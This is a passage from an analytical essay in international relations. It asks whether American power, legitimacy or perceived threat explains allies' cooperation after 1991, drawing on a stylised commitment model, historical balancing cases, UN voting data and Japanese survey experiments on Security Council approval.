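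Hypocrisy does a state more harm when other governments can no longer pretend not to notice it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who had worked for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the American military had hacked Chinese military computers, mobile-phone companies and a leading university. Most experts had already assumed something like this, and Chinese officials had avoided raising it. Once the documents were public, Beijing would have looked weak if it had stayed silent. Farrell and Finnemore wrote that the leaks had forced Washington to give up its campaign to shame China over hacking, and they expected that it would be less and less able to act hypocritically.

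The disclosures did Washington less harm than predicted. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and no government left an American alliance over the disclosures. The allies' interest in the order was evidently stronger than their offence. This counts against a simple legitimacy account in which exposure quickly leads allies to defect, although a loss of trust might show only later, in how readily they agree to the next request.

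Farrell and Finnemore also warned against ending hypocrisy by abandoning the principles. A leader that openly pursued only its own advantage would show others that it no longer cared about the order it led, and they would probably do the same. On this argument, open selfishness is more dangerous to a leader than hypocrisy, because others can still appeal to the principles a hypocrite professes.

### When a promise of restraint holds

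The figures below are invented to illustrate the commitment problem, and none of the scholars discussed here uses them. They show what a leader gains in one period, such as a year or a presidential term.

| Policy | Gains taken | Cost of enforcement | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domination | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| Restraint that others trust | 65 | 5 | 60 |
| Breaking the promise, in the period of the breach | 80 | 5 | 75 |

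A restrained leader takes less than a dominating one but ends up with more, because the dominating leader has to spend heavily on making others comply. The bottom row shows why a restrained leader might still be tempted to dominate. Once others trust it and have lowered their guard, it can take the full 80 while spending only 5 on enforcement. After that, the others stop trusting it, and it nets 55 in every later period.

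Let *w* be the weight that the leader gives to each period compared with the one before it. A weight of 1 means that it cares about the next period as much as the present one, and a weight of 0 means that it does not care about the future at all. For any weight below 1, the two courses are worth:

- keeping the promise: 60 + 60*w* + 60*w*² + … = 60 / (1 − *w*)
- breaking it: 75 + 55*w* + 55*w*² + … = 75 + 55*w* / (1 − *w*)

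Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it when 60 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 75 + 55*w* / (1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) gives 60 ≥ 75 − 20*w*, so *w* ≥ 0.75. The leader gains an extra 15 now by breaking the promise but loses 5 in every later period. Those losses match or exceed the gain only if the leader values each period at least three-quarters as much as the one before it.

Other governments can make the same calculation. If they suspect that the leader's weight on the future is below 0.75, they will resist from the start, and it will net 55 instead of 60. A leader can therefore gain by accepting a penalty for breaking its promise. If an institution imposes a one-off penalty of *p*, perhaps through lost bases, votes or trade, a breach nets 75 − *p*, and the required weight falls to (15 − *p*) / (20 − *p*). A penalty of 5 lowers the required weight to about 0.67, and a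 penalty of 10 lowers it to 0.5. With a penalty of 15, even a leader that cared nothing for the future would have no reason to break its word. A strong state might want to bind itself in this way because it incurs no penalty as long as it keeps its word.

The result depends on how long others distrust the leader after a breach. If they trusted it again after three periods, it would lose at most 15 in total, and any leader that valued the future even slightly less than the present would commit the breach for the immediate gain. Wohlforth argued that a leader can expect to recover lost goodwill as long as its lead survives. If he is right, the punishment may be too short to deter a breach, and restraint would depend more on institutions that penalize one immediately.

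Easier enforcement would also weaken restraint. If the resources needed for domination fell from 25 to 20, domination would net 60, as much as restraint does. Without a penalty, any leader that discounted the future at all would then break its promise. Ikenberry is right that a wide gap makes the leader more able to bear restraint, but if the gap also makes domination easier, the leader has less reason to choose restraint.

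### How real was the restraint?

Realists object that institutions reflect the power of the states that create them and do little to limit it. Some of their evidence comes from Ikenberry, who writes in *After Victory* that the United States tried to lock other states into the post-war institutions while leaving itself as free as possible. The United States can also veto any UN Security Council resolution.

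He replies that the institutions still set some limits on how the United States could use its power, even though it had designed them to its own advantage. This is plausible, because a state that writes a rule to suit itself may find it inconvenient twenty years later. But to confirm it, we would need cases in which American officials wanted to do something, had the means, and held back because of the rule. Such cases are hard to find, since a policy that officials quietly drop leaves little trace.

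Asia is harder for the theory to explain. The United States worked with its European allies mainly through NATO and other multilateral bodies. In East Asia it relied on separate treaties with Japan, South Korea and others, which Ikenberry compares to a hub and its spokes. An Asian ally therefore had less chance to join others in restraining Washington. If binding institutions were the main reason for loyalty, Japan should have been a less dependable ally than Germany after 1991, and there is little sign that it was. Japan had some voice because it could lobby in Washington, but the comparison suggests that protection mattered more to it than binding institutions did.

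Another objection is that the leader breaks the rules whenever the stakes are high. Ikenberry acknowledged in 2003 that the United States had used military force more than any other state in the previous fifty years, sometimes without United Nations or NATO backing. A defender can answer that no rule binds absolutely and that an institution only has to make a breach less attractive. The numerical example partly supports that answer. If a crisis raised the net gain from a breach from 75 to 95, the weight the leader must place on the future to keep its promise would rise from 0.75 to 0.875, so a promise that holds in ordinary years may fail in an emergency.

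Allies may tolerate such failures if someone else suffers from them. Breaches that affect allies directly, such as a threat against their territory or a demand that they pay for protection they had already been promised, should worry them most.

The most troubling objection is that apparent consent may be dependence. Ikenberry himself described Japan as in a "security box" because, though it might dislike relying on the United States, every alternative was riskier and more expensive. Lake adds in *Indirect Rule* that a dominant state can support an allied group inside a weaker country in exchange for the policies it prefers. He draws his cases from the Caribbean and Central America, Western Europe and the Arab Middle East. Under this kind of rule, a government's agreement is weak evidence that the rest of the country agrees.

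Ikenberry's answer draws on the Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad, who called the American position in post-war Europe an "empire by invitation" because European governments had asked the United States to stay. The invitation is evidence that they chose the arrangement, although they chose under pressure because they faced the Soviet army. Hurd would add that an arrangement that began in need or force can later win genuine acceptance, so its origins do not determine whether it is legitimate.

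An ally that follows the leader out of dependence should put up with bad treatment while it has no alternative, but look for one even when the leader treats it well. One that consents to the leadership should have little reason to look for alternatives until the treatment gets worse.

### Balancing against threats

Stephen Walt's theory lies between the material and legitimacy accounts. He argues that states balance against threats, and that power is only one part of a threat. A state is also more threatening if it is close, has forces suited to attack, or seems to intend aggression. This explains why Western Europe sided with the United States during the Cold War, even though it was the stronger superpower. The Soviet Union was nearer, had a large army in the middle of Germany, and seemed more likely to use it.

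Applied to a world with one superpower, the theory is consistent with both the calm and its possible end. Ikenberry and colleagues report Walt's view that the pressure to balance remains latent and could surface if the leading state behaved in particularly threatening ways. Because states that resist openly stand to lose so much, he expects soft balancing and other indirect methods to play a larger part than hostile alliances. He also expects nearly every important alliance to be in some way a response to the leading state, whether members want to contain, influence or exploit it.

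A state can lose legitimacy without becoming more threatening. If the United States ignored a trade ruling, its partners might think it had forfeited some of its authority but not fear for their safety. We would then expect little military response under Walt's theory, and less willing help under the legitimacy account. A state can also respect a leader's formal right to act and still arm itself in case the leader goes too far.

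Intentions are the weak point of Walt's theory. If a coalition forms, a scholar can always say that the leader must have looked threatening, and if none forms, that it must have looked harmless. Wohlforth had to avoid the same circularity when he defined his threshold. A fair test would need evidence of how threatened governments felt before they acted, from defence plans, private records or opinion surveys.

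### Where the predictions differ

Ikenberry did not expect a hostile alliance even if the United States behaved badly. In *Strategic Reactions to American Preeminence* he contrasted "liberal" leadership, based on consultation and shared rules, with "imperial" leadership, based on coercion and unilateral action. The more imperial Washington became, the more reason other states would have to resist it or move away. But like Wohlforth, he doubted that they could assemble a bloc strong enough to challenge it, and he noted that nuclear weapons protected the other major powers from conquest even without allies.

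He also thought that war among the Western democracies and Japan had become unthinkable and would remain so even if their disputes grew harsher. The power and legitimacy explanations therefore differ little on coalitions or great-power wars as long as the lead is wide and American protection continues. They would differ more clearly if the lead shrank. Power-transition theorists, whose argument Ikenberry and colleagues summarise, expect major war to become more likely as a challenger approaches the leader's strength. In Ikenberry's theory, partners inside a restrained order have good reason to stay in it even after the leader's advantage has shrunk.

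The predictions about willing compliance differ in both situations, so allies' readiness to help is a better test than the absence of a coalition. In the table, the leader is assumed to keep protecting its allies.

| Situation | Outcome | If the size of the lead matters most | If restraint and consent matter most | If perceived threat matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead stays large, restraint falls | Coalition against the leader | Does not form | Unlikely, but states resist more and reduce their dependence | Soft balancing first, then hard balancing if states fear for their safety |
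| Lead stays large, restraint falls | War between great powers | Unlikely | Very unlikely among democracies, less certain elsewhere | More likely with states that feel threatened |
| Lead stays large, restraint falls | Willing compliance | Little lasting change | Falls, even among states with no fear of attack | Falls among states that feel threatened, holds among those that fear a neighbour more |
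| Lead shrinks, restraint stays | Coalition against the leader | More likely as its cost falls | Does not form among the leader's partners | Unlikely unless the leader looks dangerous |
| Lead shrinks, restraint stays | War between great powers | More likely as a challenger catches up | Unlikely among members of the order | Depends on how threatening the challenger and the leader appear to each other |
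| Lead shrinks, restraint stays | Willing compliance | Falls along with the lead | Largely continues | Continues where states fear the challenger more than the leader |

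## What earlier centuries show about balancing and restraint

After 1991 a wide American lead coincided with a fair degree of American restraint, so that period alone cannot settle whether power or legitimacy held the order together. Earlier leading states varied more. Some conquered their neighbours, others mostly traded with them, and their advantages ranged from slight to crushing. Their history also tests the assumption that other states balance against a dominant one, which made the calm after 1991 look strange. Waltz believed that such balancing had occurred "through all of the centuries we can contemplate", but the evidence came almost entirely from modern Europe.

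### State systems that ended in domination

*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents eight case studies, beginning with Assyria's expansion in the Middle East after 900 BCE. The studies also include the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Most of these states had rivals across a land border, so balance-of-power theory should have fit them well.

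The editors counted a state as balancing only if it acted to stop another from dominating the whole system, whether by forming alliances, building up its own strength or copying the stronger state's methods. They classed helping the strongest state defeat a local rival as bandwagoning. They used "hegemony" to mean effective control over another state's foreign policy, which is more than leadership. They examined how states behaved as well as how each contest ended, since a coalition could form as the theory predicts and still lose.

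Kaufman and colleagues report that these cases ended in hegemony "over and over again." In ancient China, for example, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BCE and founded the first Chinese empire. The rivals had formed several coalitions against Qin in the previous century, when together they were still stronger than it was, but the coalitions broke up. Qi, the state farthest from Qin, stayed out of the final wars and was the last to surrender.

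Balancing can fail partly because distant states free-ride. States on the front line may accept a mild form of control because they fear destruction. An ambitious ruler can encourage both by offering a share of the spoils or bribing a rival's officials, tactics that the political scientist Victoria Hui emphasises in her work on China. Copying the stronger state's reforms is also hard, because reforms that strengthen a government usually hurt powerful people at home, who resist them.

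Governments may also misjudge which state is the greater danger. In about 200 BCE, Rhodes, Pergamon and Athens asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon, who was much closer to them. Rome defeated Philip and within about fifty years dominated Greece. This is an ancient precedent for Lundestad's "empire by invitation", but it ended worse because Rome did not remain restrained.

Conquest strengthened a state only if it could govern what it had taken, and the editors give considerable weight to administrative skill. Expansion could also create new opponents, by drawing in peoples on the edge of the system or provoking rebellions among peoples with a strong local identity. Geography had no consistent effect. The Aegean helped protect Greece from Persia, but the Romans used the Mediterranean as a highway.

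If balancing failed this often, the absence of a coalition against the United States after 1991 needs less explanation than Waltz supposed. It is also weaker evidence for the material account. Qin's rivals failed to combine effectively long before its lead became insurmountable, so the lack of a coalition does not prove that the American lead had passed Wohlforth's threshold. Nor is it evidence of consent, since Qin's victims did not want to be conquered.

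The eight cases cannot show how often balancing fails in general, because all of them involved some states that already dominated others, and systems that ended in a great empire have probably left historians more to study. But they are enough to refute a law that is supposed to hold everywhere. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, a review of four books on the subject, Nexon thought that a weak version of the theory might survive. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, he explained that this version would have to separate the pressures Waltz described from his predictions about how the whole system turns out. States would still worry about relative power, but a balance would not necessarily follow.

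The study offers less evidence on binding institutions, because the editors found no important international organisations in the ancient world. East Asia comes closest to a test of restraint. The political scientist David Kang, who wrote the chapter on East Asia, attributes the region's stability to Chinese power, commercial interests, China's identity and an accepted ranking of states.

Relations between China and Vietnam fit this mixture. The Ming dynasty invaded Vietnam in 1406 and tried to rule it as a province, but a rebellion drove the Chinese out by 1427. Vietnam's new rulers then sent tribute to the Ming emperor, acknowledging his higher rank while governing their own country. The two states fought no other major war before the Ming fell in 1644, although a Chinese army gathered on the border in the late 1530s. China was far larger throughout, so its change in policy explains the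 calm better than the size of its lead does. But Vietnam may have paid tribute out of prudence, and the Ming had learned how hard it would be to occupy the country.

### Why armies alarm neighbours more than navies

Balance-of-power theory originated in Europe and fits European history better, but only for some kinds of leading state. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) reported that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers or against sea powers that posed a comparable threat of dominance in the wider world.

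*Balancing on Land and at Sea* traces alliances over about five centuries, beginning in the late fifteenth century. It finds that balancing coalitions were frequent in Europe and far less common in the global system. When power in the global system was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller. Great powers allied with the leading sea power more often, and in larger groups, than against it.

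*Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) gives their explanation at length, starting from the premise that governments most want to protect their territory and constitution. A large army can seize land, remove a government and impose a new social order. A navy can blockade a port or take a distant colony, but it cannot occupy another great power's capital. Leading sea powers have also tended to have small armies and to want access to markets more than land in Europe. Other governments may resent the terms of trade, but they fear invasion far more.

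A strong sea power is also a useful ally, because it can help against a threatening neighbour, offer access to a rich trading system, or share the spoils of a war it is likely to win. On this argument, Britain's main aim in Europe was to stop any state from controlling enough of the continent's resources to challenge it at sea. Weaker continental states usually shared that aim.

Combined with Wohlforth's threshold, these findings suggest that a land power provokes a coalition when it is strong enough to endanger every other state but not so strong that resistance looks hopeless. For a sea power, that range of strength may hardly exist.

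The contrast matters because the United States, an offshore state that projects its strength through fleets, aircraft and satellites, resembles Britain more than Napoleonic France. If Levy and Thompson are right, the record of earlier sea powers suggests we should expect the calm after 1991 even without an insurmountable American lead or unusual American generosity. Britain in the mid-nineteenth century had a small army and fought ruthless colonial wars in Asia, yet the European great powers formed no alliance against it. Britain mostly left their home territory alone, a kind of restraint that came more from the limits of naval power than from any promise.

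But many of the alliances that Levy and Thompson describe bear on both halves of their finding. When Austria, Prussia and Russia joined Britain against Napoleon, they were both balancing against a land power and allying with the leading sea power, so their choice of Britain owed a good deal to their fear of France. The comparison with the 1990s is less exact because no land power was then close to dominating Europe or Asia. The decades after 1815 are a better match, and they support Levy and Thompson's finding, but they are only one case.

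Sea powers have also faced coalitions. During the American War of Independence, France, Spain and the Dutch Republic all went to war with Britain. In 1780 Russia organised a league of neutral states to resist British searches of their ships, an early example of something like soft balancing. Britain lost thirteen colonies but remained the leading naval power. Its enemies wanted to weaken it while it was distracted, which suggests that a sea power's rivals may act on an opportunity even if they do not fear conquest.

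An offshore leader seldom threatens the survival of other great powers, but smaller states within reach of its forces have less reason to feel safe, which fits Monteiro's account of the wars that followed 1991. *By Land or by Sea* (2025) draws a sharper contrast between continental and maritime powers. It argues that continental rulers fight over territory and invent enemies to justify repression at home, while maritime states, protected by the sea, build wealth through industry and trade. This overstates the difference, since maritime Britain conquered India and the United States took nearly half of Mexico's territory in the 1840s.

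### Four post-war settlements

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919, 1945 and the years after the Cold War, asking in each case how far the leading state could bind itself and its partners.

In a review, the historian Alex Roland summarises Ikenberry's argument that Britain restrained its power in 1815 in return for the other great powers' commitment to settle their affairs through regular conferences. The commitment was loose. There was no permanent organisation, and Britain itself distanced itself from the conferences in the early 1820s, when the continental monarchies wanted to use them to suppress revolutions.

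The settlement of 1919 was more ambitious on paper. President Woodrow Wilson's League of Nations had a written covenant and a permanent council, but the US Senate rejected the peace treaty, so the strongest victor never joined.

Roland explains that after 1945 the United States in effect built two orders. It used ordinary economic, political and military pressure to contain the communist bloc, and it tied itself to Western Europe and Japan through trade rules and alliances.

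After the Cold War, the United States and its allies largely extended this Western order. NATO admitted former members of the Soviet bloc, and governments founded the World Trade Organization in 1995. Russia got a forum for consulting with NATO but no vote on the alliance's decisions. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Security Council's authorisation and over Russian and Chinese objections. The alliance held together, but the bombing showed Russia that the new arrangements did little to restrain the United States when the two countries disagreed.

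| Settlement | How far it bound the leading state | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 1815 | Loosely, through conferences that Britain could ignore | 39 years until Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimea, 99 until the First World War |
| 1919 | Hardly at all, since the United States stayed out of the League | 20 years until the Second World War |
| 1945, among the Western allies and Japan | Most closely, through NATO, trade rules and troops stationed abroad | No war among the main members in 81 years |
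| After the Cold War | Closely towards allies, loosely towards Russia | No war among the main Western members in 35 years, but Russia seized Crimea after 23 |

The settlement that bound states most closely was followed by the longest peace. The pattern is weaker among the others, because the informal conferences of 1815 preceded a much longer peace than the League did. Ikenberry can answer that the League failed because its natural leader stayed away. That is fair, but the material account also predicts trouble when the strongest state withdraws, so 1919 is a poor test between the two accounts.

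Much else changed between 1919 and 1945. American power was greater, which gave Washington more to offer in exchange for cooperation, in Roland's summary. Western Europe faced the Soviet army, and from 1945 nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more dangerous. Ikenberry himself gives much of the credit to the spread of democracy and new kinds of international institution. He argues that only these produced an order that went beyond balance-of-power politics. All these conditions favoured a lasting Western settlement, and we cannot tell from one success which of them it needed.

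The fourth settlement was mostly an enlargement of the third, so it adds less evidence than a new case would. States that joined NATO stayed loyal to it, while Russia, which remained outside, eventually used force to change the settlement. This is what we would expect if the binding argument were right. But Russia was also the only dissatisfied European state strong enough to try, and NATO had admitted some of its new members because they feared Russia.

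We also cannot tell from Ikenberry's cases whether harsher settlements fail sooner, because he leaves out victors who never tried restraint. Roland notes that Ikenberry concentrates on states whose aims went beyond seizing power and territory for their own sake.

The Soviet Union is one such comparison, because it also won in 1945 and built an order in the countries its army had occupied. That order lasted about 44 years, longer than the peace of 1815 held before the Crimean War and more than twice as long as the settlement of 1919. Coercion can evidently sustain an order for decades if the leading state is willing to keep enforcing it. When Mikhail Gorbachev declined to send in troops in 1989, communist governments across Eastern Europe fell within months, and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, dissolved in 1991. NATO lost its main enemy at the same time and kept all its members.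 Their willingness to stay is better evidence that the American-led order rested on consent than the length of the peace is, though material power may also explain it, since the United States was still rich and powerful in 1991 while the Soviet economy was collapsing.

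## What statistics and survey experiments show

The Warsaw Pact and NATO are only two alliances, and history offers few other pairs as instructive, so political scientists have looked for larger samples. Some have compared how dozens of governments arm, trade and vote. Others have asked thousands of people whether they would support an American war under varying conditions. It is easier to learn from these studies how often states cooperate with the United States than why, because consent and dependence can lead to the same budget or the same vote.

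### Defence spending under American protection

Lake's view of authority as an exchange implies that states under American protection should arm less and follow Washington more readily. To test this, he had to measure authority, which no government reports. *Rules and Enforcement*, a teaching text on international politics, describes the two indexes he built. The security index combines the number of American troops per head of a country's population with whether the country has many allies or only the United States. The economic index combines how closely a country's monetary policy follows American policy with how much the country depends on trade with the United States.

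Each component is somewhat related to authority. A government that hosts a large American garrison would find it hard to fight a war that Washington opposed. One that pegs its currency to the dollar gives up some control over its own interest rates.

Lake compared these indexes with military budgets across many countries and found that states subordinate to the United States spend less on defence. In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), he reported that such states were also more open to trade and more likely to join American-led military coalitions.

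The objection that the United States tends to station troops where war seems likely, as in South Korea, strengthens the result on defence spending. A government that expects war normally spends more on its forces, so the effect should have been harder to find. It is more difficult to rule out that weak armed forces lead a country to seek protection. Japan, for example, had renounced war in its constitution four years before it signed its first security treaty with the United States in 1951.

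Low defence spending does not favour either account of the American-led order, since Wohlforth also expected protected states to save money on arms. Joining a coalition is better evidence, because a distant war usually does little for the joiner's own safety. But a government may join mainly to keep its ally's protection. South Korea sent more than 300,000 soldiers to Vietnam over the course of the war, partly because it feared that Washington would otherwise move American divisions out of Korea.

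The indexes cannot settle whether material power or legitimacy held the order together, because they measure a country's need for American protection as directly as American authority over it. A country with a large American garrison and no other ally scores high whether its people admire American leadership or merely fear their neighbour.

Lake's theory also implies that states with the same protector should seldom fight each other if it helps their region move towards a more peaceful order. *Regional hierarchy* ranks regional orders from balances of power, generally the least peaceful, through concerts and collective security organisations, to communities of states and full integration. Western Europe since 1945 fits well, but its members were also democracies with a common enemy. The theory fits less well elsewhere. El Salvador and Honduras fought a short war in 1969, and Britain and Argentina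 fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, although all four were American allies.

### Voting at the United Nations

The political scientist Erik Voeten has estimated where governments stand from their votes in the United Nations General Assembly, where nearly every state votes on dozens of resolutions a year. A statistical model places states with similar voting records close together on a line, and a state's place on the line is called its "ideal point". In a 2004 study, Voeten found that the gap between the United States and most other members had widened after the Cold War. Goldsmith and Horiuchi's *In Search of Soft Power* (2012) cites his finding that Russia's position barely moved until 1994 and then shifted rapidly away from the American one, and connects the shift with Russian anger at American involvement in the former Yugoslavia.

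A gap can widen for reasons that have little to do with resistance. The simplest measure, the share of votes on which two states agree, depends heavily on the agenda. Suppose a government always opposes the United States on Israel and always supports it on human rights. If the Assembly votes five times on each subject, the two agree half the time. If eight of the next year's ten votes concern Israel, agreement falls to 20 per cent, though neither government has changed its position. Ideal-point models reduce this problem by taking into account how all states voted on each resolution.

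The gap between American votes and those of other states can also widen because the United States changes its own position. In 2016 it abstained for the first time on the UN General Assembly's annual resolution against the American embargo of Cuba. The next year, under a new president, it voted against the resolution again, while almost every other state voted as before.

UN votes in 2003 are a poor guide to which governments would help Washington. Goldsmith and Horiuchi used fourteen resolutions that the State Department listed as important that year. France, Germany, Britain and Poland each had a 67 per cent agreement rate with the United States, yet Britain and Poland joined the invasion of Iraq while France and Germany led the opposition to it. The Philippines, whose agreement rate was only 25 per cent, sent troops to Iraq.

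Assembly votes are largely symbolic, so a government can register disagreement with little consequence. They may therefore be a fair measure of what governments think, but they are a weak measure of what they will risk. Even symbolic votes can reflect dependence on the United States. Goldsmith and Horiuchi estimate that countries that received more American economic aid per person voted with the United States more often, after allowing for wealth, alliances and other differences. Drift away from American positions at the United Nations is thus consistent with declining legitimacy, but we should not treat it as balancing unless governments also begin to withhold help that matters.

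### Foreign publics and troops for Iraq

Goldsmith and Horiuchi wanted to know whether governments take into account what their citizens think of American policy. They used Gallup International surveys conducted in 58 countries between June 2002 and May 2003. Respondents said whether American foreign policy had a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect on their country. Each country's score was the share who answered "positive" minus the share who answered "negative".

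They then looked at three decisions from 2003: whether a government sent troops to Iraq, whether it brought into force an agreement not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, and how it voted in the United Nations General Assembly. They expected public opinion to matter most where the public was paying attention. Newspapers outside the United States printed about ten times as many articles on the Iraq War as on the court, and usually more than twenty times as many as on the General Assembly.

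| Decision in 2003 | 29 countries with less favourable publics | 29 countries with more favourable publics | Estimated change from unfavourable to favourable opinion, other factors held at their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent troops to Iraq | 21% | 55% | 0.2% to 64.1% |
| Court agreement in force | 10% | 31% | 0.8% to 5.6% |
| Agreement with the United States on important UN votes | 52% | 51% | 47.5% to 55.8% |

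The last column compares a country one standard deviation below the average score with a country one standard deviation above it. The estimates adjust for eleven other characteristics, including wealth, trade, American military aid and alliance ties.

The jump from 0.2 to 64.1 per cent is hard to trust. Only 22 of the 58 countries sent troops, which is few for a model with twelve explanatory variables, and six of those 22 had publics in the less favourable half. When opinion is the only explanatory variable, the published coefficients imply a rise from about 20 to 57 per cent, which is still large and is close to the raw figures.

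Leaders who planned to send troops might have persuaded their publics beforehand, in which case the decision would have shaped opinion. Goldsmith and Horiuchi therefore repeated the analysis using only surveys that ended by January 2003, before the invasion and before Washington began publicly asking for occupation troops. The association with sending troops was smaller but still significant, while the association with court agreements was no longer significant.

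Another problem is that Goldsmith and Horiuchi allowed for NATO membership but not for candidacy, although countries waiting to join had an obvious reason to please Washington. The sample includes eight such countries, among them Bulgaria, Romania and the three Baltic states. Seven of the eight sent troops, and seven had publics in the more favourable half. Without these eight countries, 45 per cent of the more favourable group sent troops, compared with 18 per cent of the less favourable group. The gap shrinks from about 34 percentage points to 28, so candidacy explains some of the pattern but not most of it.

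Turkey is the best single case for the influence of public opinion. Its government agreed to let American forces invade Iraq from Turkish territory, and Washington offered $26 billion in financial support. But 66 per cent of Turks thought American policy harmed their country, and members of parliament received hundreds of text messages a day urging them to vote no. On 1 March 2003 parliament refused permission. Bulgaria's government also wanted to help, and only 28 per cent of Bulgarians held a negative view of American policy. Its parliament approved participation with no votes against.

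South Korea, Japan and Germany provide evidence for the opposite view. Their scores were almost identical (−0.36, −0.36 and −0.35), but South Korea sent troops in 2003 and Japan followed early the next year, while Germany sent none. South Korea and Japan were within range of North Korean missiles and relied on American forces to deter an attack, whereas Germany no longer had a comparable threat nearby. Three countries are too few to prove much, but the difference is what we would expect if the need for protection can outweigh unfriendly public opinion.

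Robert Keohane and Peter Katzenstein, however, found no association between opinion of the United States and membership of the "coalition of the willing" that Washington announced, according to Goldsmith and Horiuchi. Some of the 49 members on that list contributed no soldiers. Opinion may matter little when a government only has to declare its support and more when it has to risk lives. Goldsmith and Horiuchi's own measure has a related flaw because it treats every contingent alike. Iceland, which has no army, counts as a sender of troops along with Britain.

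The study supports the claim that foreign opinion affects cooperation, but opinion is not the same as legitimacy. The survey asked whether American policy was good for the respondent's country. In Hurd's terms, a yes is closer to a judgment of self-interest than to a belief that the United States ought to lead. A Pole who answered yes may have thought American policy was useful to Poland but unfair to most of the world.

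Foreign approval does not appear to follow military strength automatically. *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush) compared people interviewed just before the first day of a foreign leader's visit with people interviewed just after it, 32,456 in all. Visits raised public approval, especially when the news media covered them, and in most cases leaders of militarily stronger countries had no apparent advantage. This fits poorly with Wohlforth's view that goodwill largely follows from the lead, although a visit is a small event and the comparison does not explain why some countries already enjoy more approval than others.

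### Experiments on Security Council approval

Survey experiments avoid some of these difficulties. Every respondent reads nearly the same story, but the researcher changes a detail at random, so a difference between the groups' answers probably comes from that detail. In a Japanese sample, for example, Japan's dependence on the United States is the same for every group, so it cannot explain why one group supports an American war more than another.

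Atsushi Tago and Maki Ikeda used this method in *An 'A' for Effort* (2013), with about 2,000 respondents in Japan. Tago explains in *Ignore the vetoes, and forget about Coalitions of the Willing* (2015) that they chose Japan partly because its pacifist constitution and general opposition to war should make any increase in support easier to detect. One scenario involved an American naval operation against pirates. In the other, the United States intervened in an oil-rich Middle Eastern country whose dictator had ordered mass killings.

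Some respondents read that the UN Security Council had approved the operation, unanimously or narrowly. Others read that Russia and China had vetoed it, or that the United States had withdrawn its request because it expected to lose. On a scale from 1 to 4, average support for the operation against pirates was 2.67 after unanimous approval, 2.59 after the vetoes and 2.25 after the withdrawal. For the intervention against the dictator, the averages were 2.39, 2.39 and 2.13. Withdrawing the request reduced support by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points, or between a third and a half of a standard deviation.

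The vetoes did change respondents' views of the operation's legality. In the piracy scenario, their average legality rating fell from 2.63 to 2.03. They still supported the operation almost as much, so they evidently did not think an operation had to be legal to deserve support. Tago and Ikeda concluded that the Japanese public gave Washington credit for trying. A multinational coalition, by contrast, added little to support.

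Matsumura and Tago (2019), in *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization*, tested that conclusion more strictly by varying which country cast the veto. If the effort alone earned support, a French veto should reduce support no more than a Russian one. They surveyed 2,149 people in 2014 and another 1,257 in 2018, using the scenario about the dictator. The table gives the percentages who approved of the American operation and who would send Japanese forces to help.

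| Security Council outcome | American operation, 2014 | Japanese forces, 2014 | American operation, 2018 | Japanese forces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | 52 | 38 | 63 | 54 |
| Russian veto | 51 | 35 | not asked | not asked |
| Chinese veto | 48 | 30 | not asked | not asked |
| British veto | 41 | 25 | not asked | not asked |
| French veto | 38 | 23 | 45 | 39 |
| American withdrawal | 36 | 23 | 35 | 28 |

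Each of the 2014 groups had just over 300 people, so two percentages have to differ by about eight points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The results for the French and Russian vetoes differ by 13 points, well over that threshold, while those for the British and Chinese vetoes differ by seven, which is not quite enough on its own. The French result also reappeared in 2018, when a veto lowered support for the American operation by 18 points, so effort was clearly not all that mattered.

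Matsumura and Tago also asked why support changed. The groups differed in whether they thought the operation was legitimate, legal and good for international society, but hardly differed in the cost, casualties and length of war they expected. This is some of the best evidence that approval works through legitimacy and not just through a calculation of costs. But respondents answered these questions after saying whether they supported the operation, so some may have adjusted their reasons to fit. They also thought failure more likely after some outcomes than others, which is a practical worry rather than one about legitimacy. Both samples were internet volunteers in a country with unusually high confidence in the United Nations.

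### Whose approval counts

Matsumura and Tago attribute their results to surprise. People expect Russia to oppose the United States, so they learn little from a Russian veto, but they take a French veto as a sign that something is wrong with the plan. Jonathan Chu, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, prefers an explanation based on identity, in which people look to countries they regard as similar to their own. On this view, Japanese respondents discount a Chinese veto because they do not see China as part of their group.

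In *Social Cues*, Chu (2025) tested this by separating the Security Council's endorsement from NATO's. In two Japanese surveys from 2015, with 7,852 respondents in the main analysis, he varied whether each body endorsed an American humanitarian intervention. Compared with opposition from both, approval by the Security Council alone raised support by about 7 percentage points, and approval by NATO alone by about 16. Once NATO had approved, adding the Security Council's approval made no significant difference.

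Surprise does not explain this well. NATO usually sides with the United States, so people should learn less from its approval than from that of a council on which Russia and China hold vetoes. Matsumura and Tago's own 2018 survey also counts against surprise. They told some respondents that Russian and Chinese approval was rare, which should have made it more impressive, but support did not rise. They attribute this to people giving more weight to bad news. That may be right, but Chu's explanation accounts for both results without an extra assumption.

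Chu tested whether a fear that the United States would have to fight alone might also explain the effect of NATO's approval. Some American respondents learned how much the intervention would cost, how many lives it would save and that no American ground troops would take part. NATO's endorsement raised support by about the same amount with this information (26.9 percentage points) as without it (25.7 points). Practical considerations played some part, though. In another American survey, part of NATO's effect came from a belief that its involvement would help stop the crisis from spreading.

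In a survey of 1,839 Egyptians, by contrast, endorsement by NATO or the Security Council had no significant effect on support for an American intervention, while the Arab League's endorsement raised it by almost 6 points. If these results hold more widely, a leading state cannot expect one institution's approval to give it legitimacy everywhere. Approval from fellow democracies may help it keep the rich allies whose choice mattered most after 1991, but may do little to win it support in Egypt.

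### From answers to decisions

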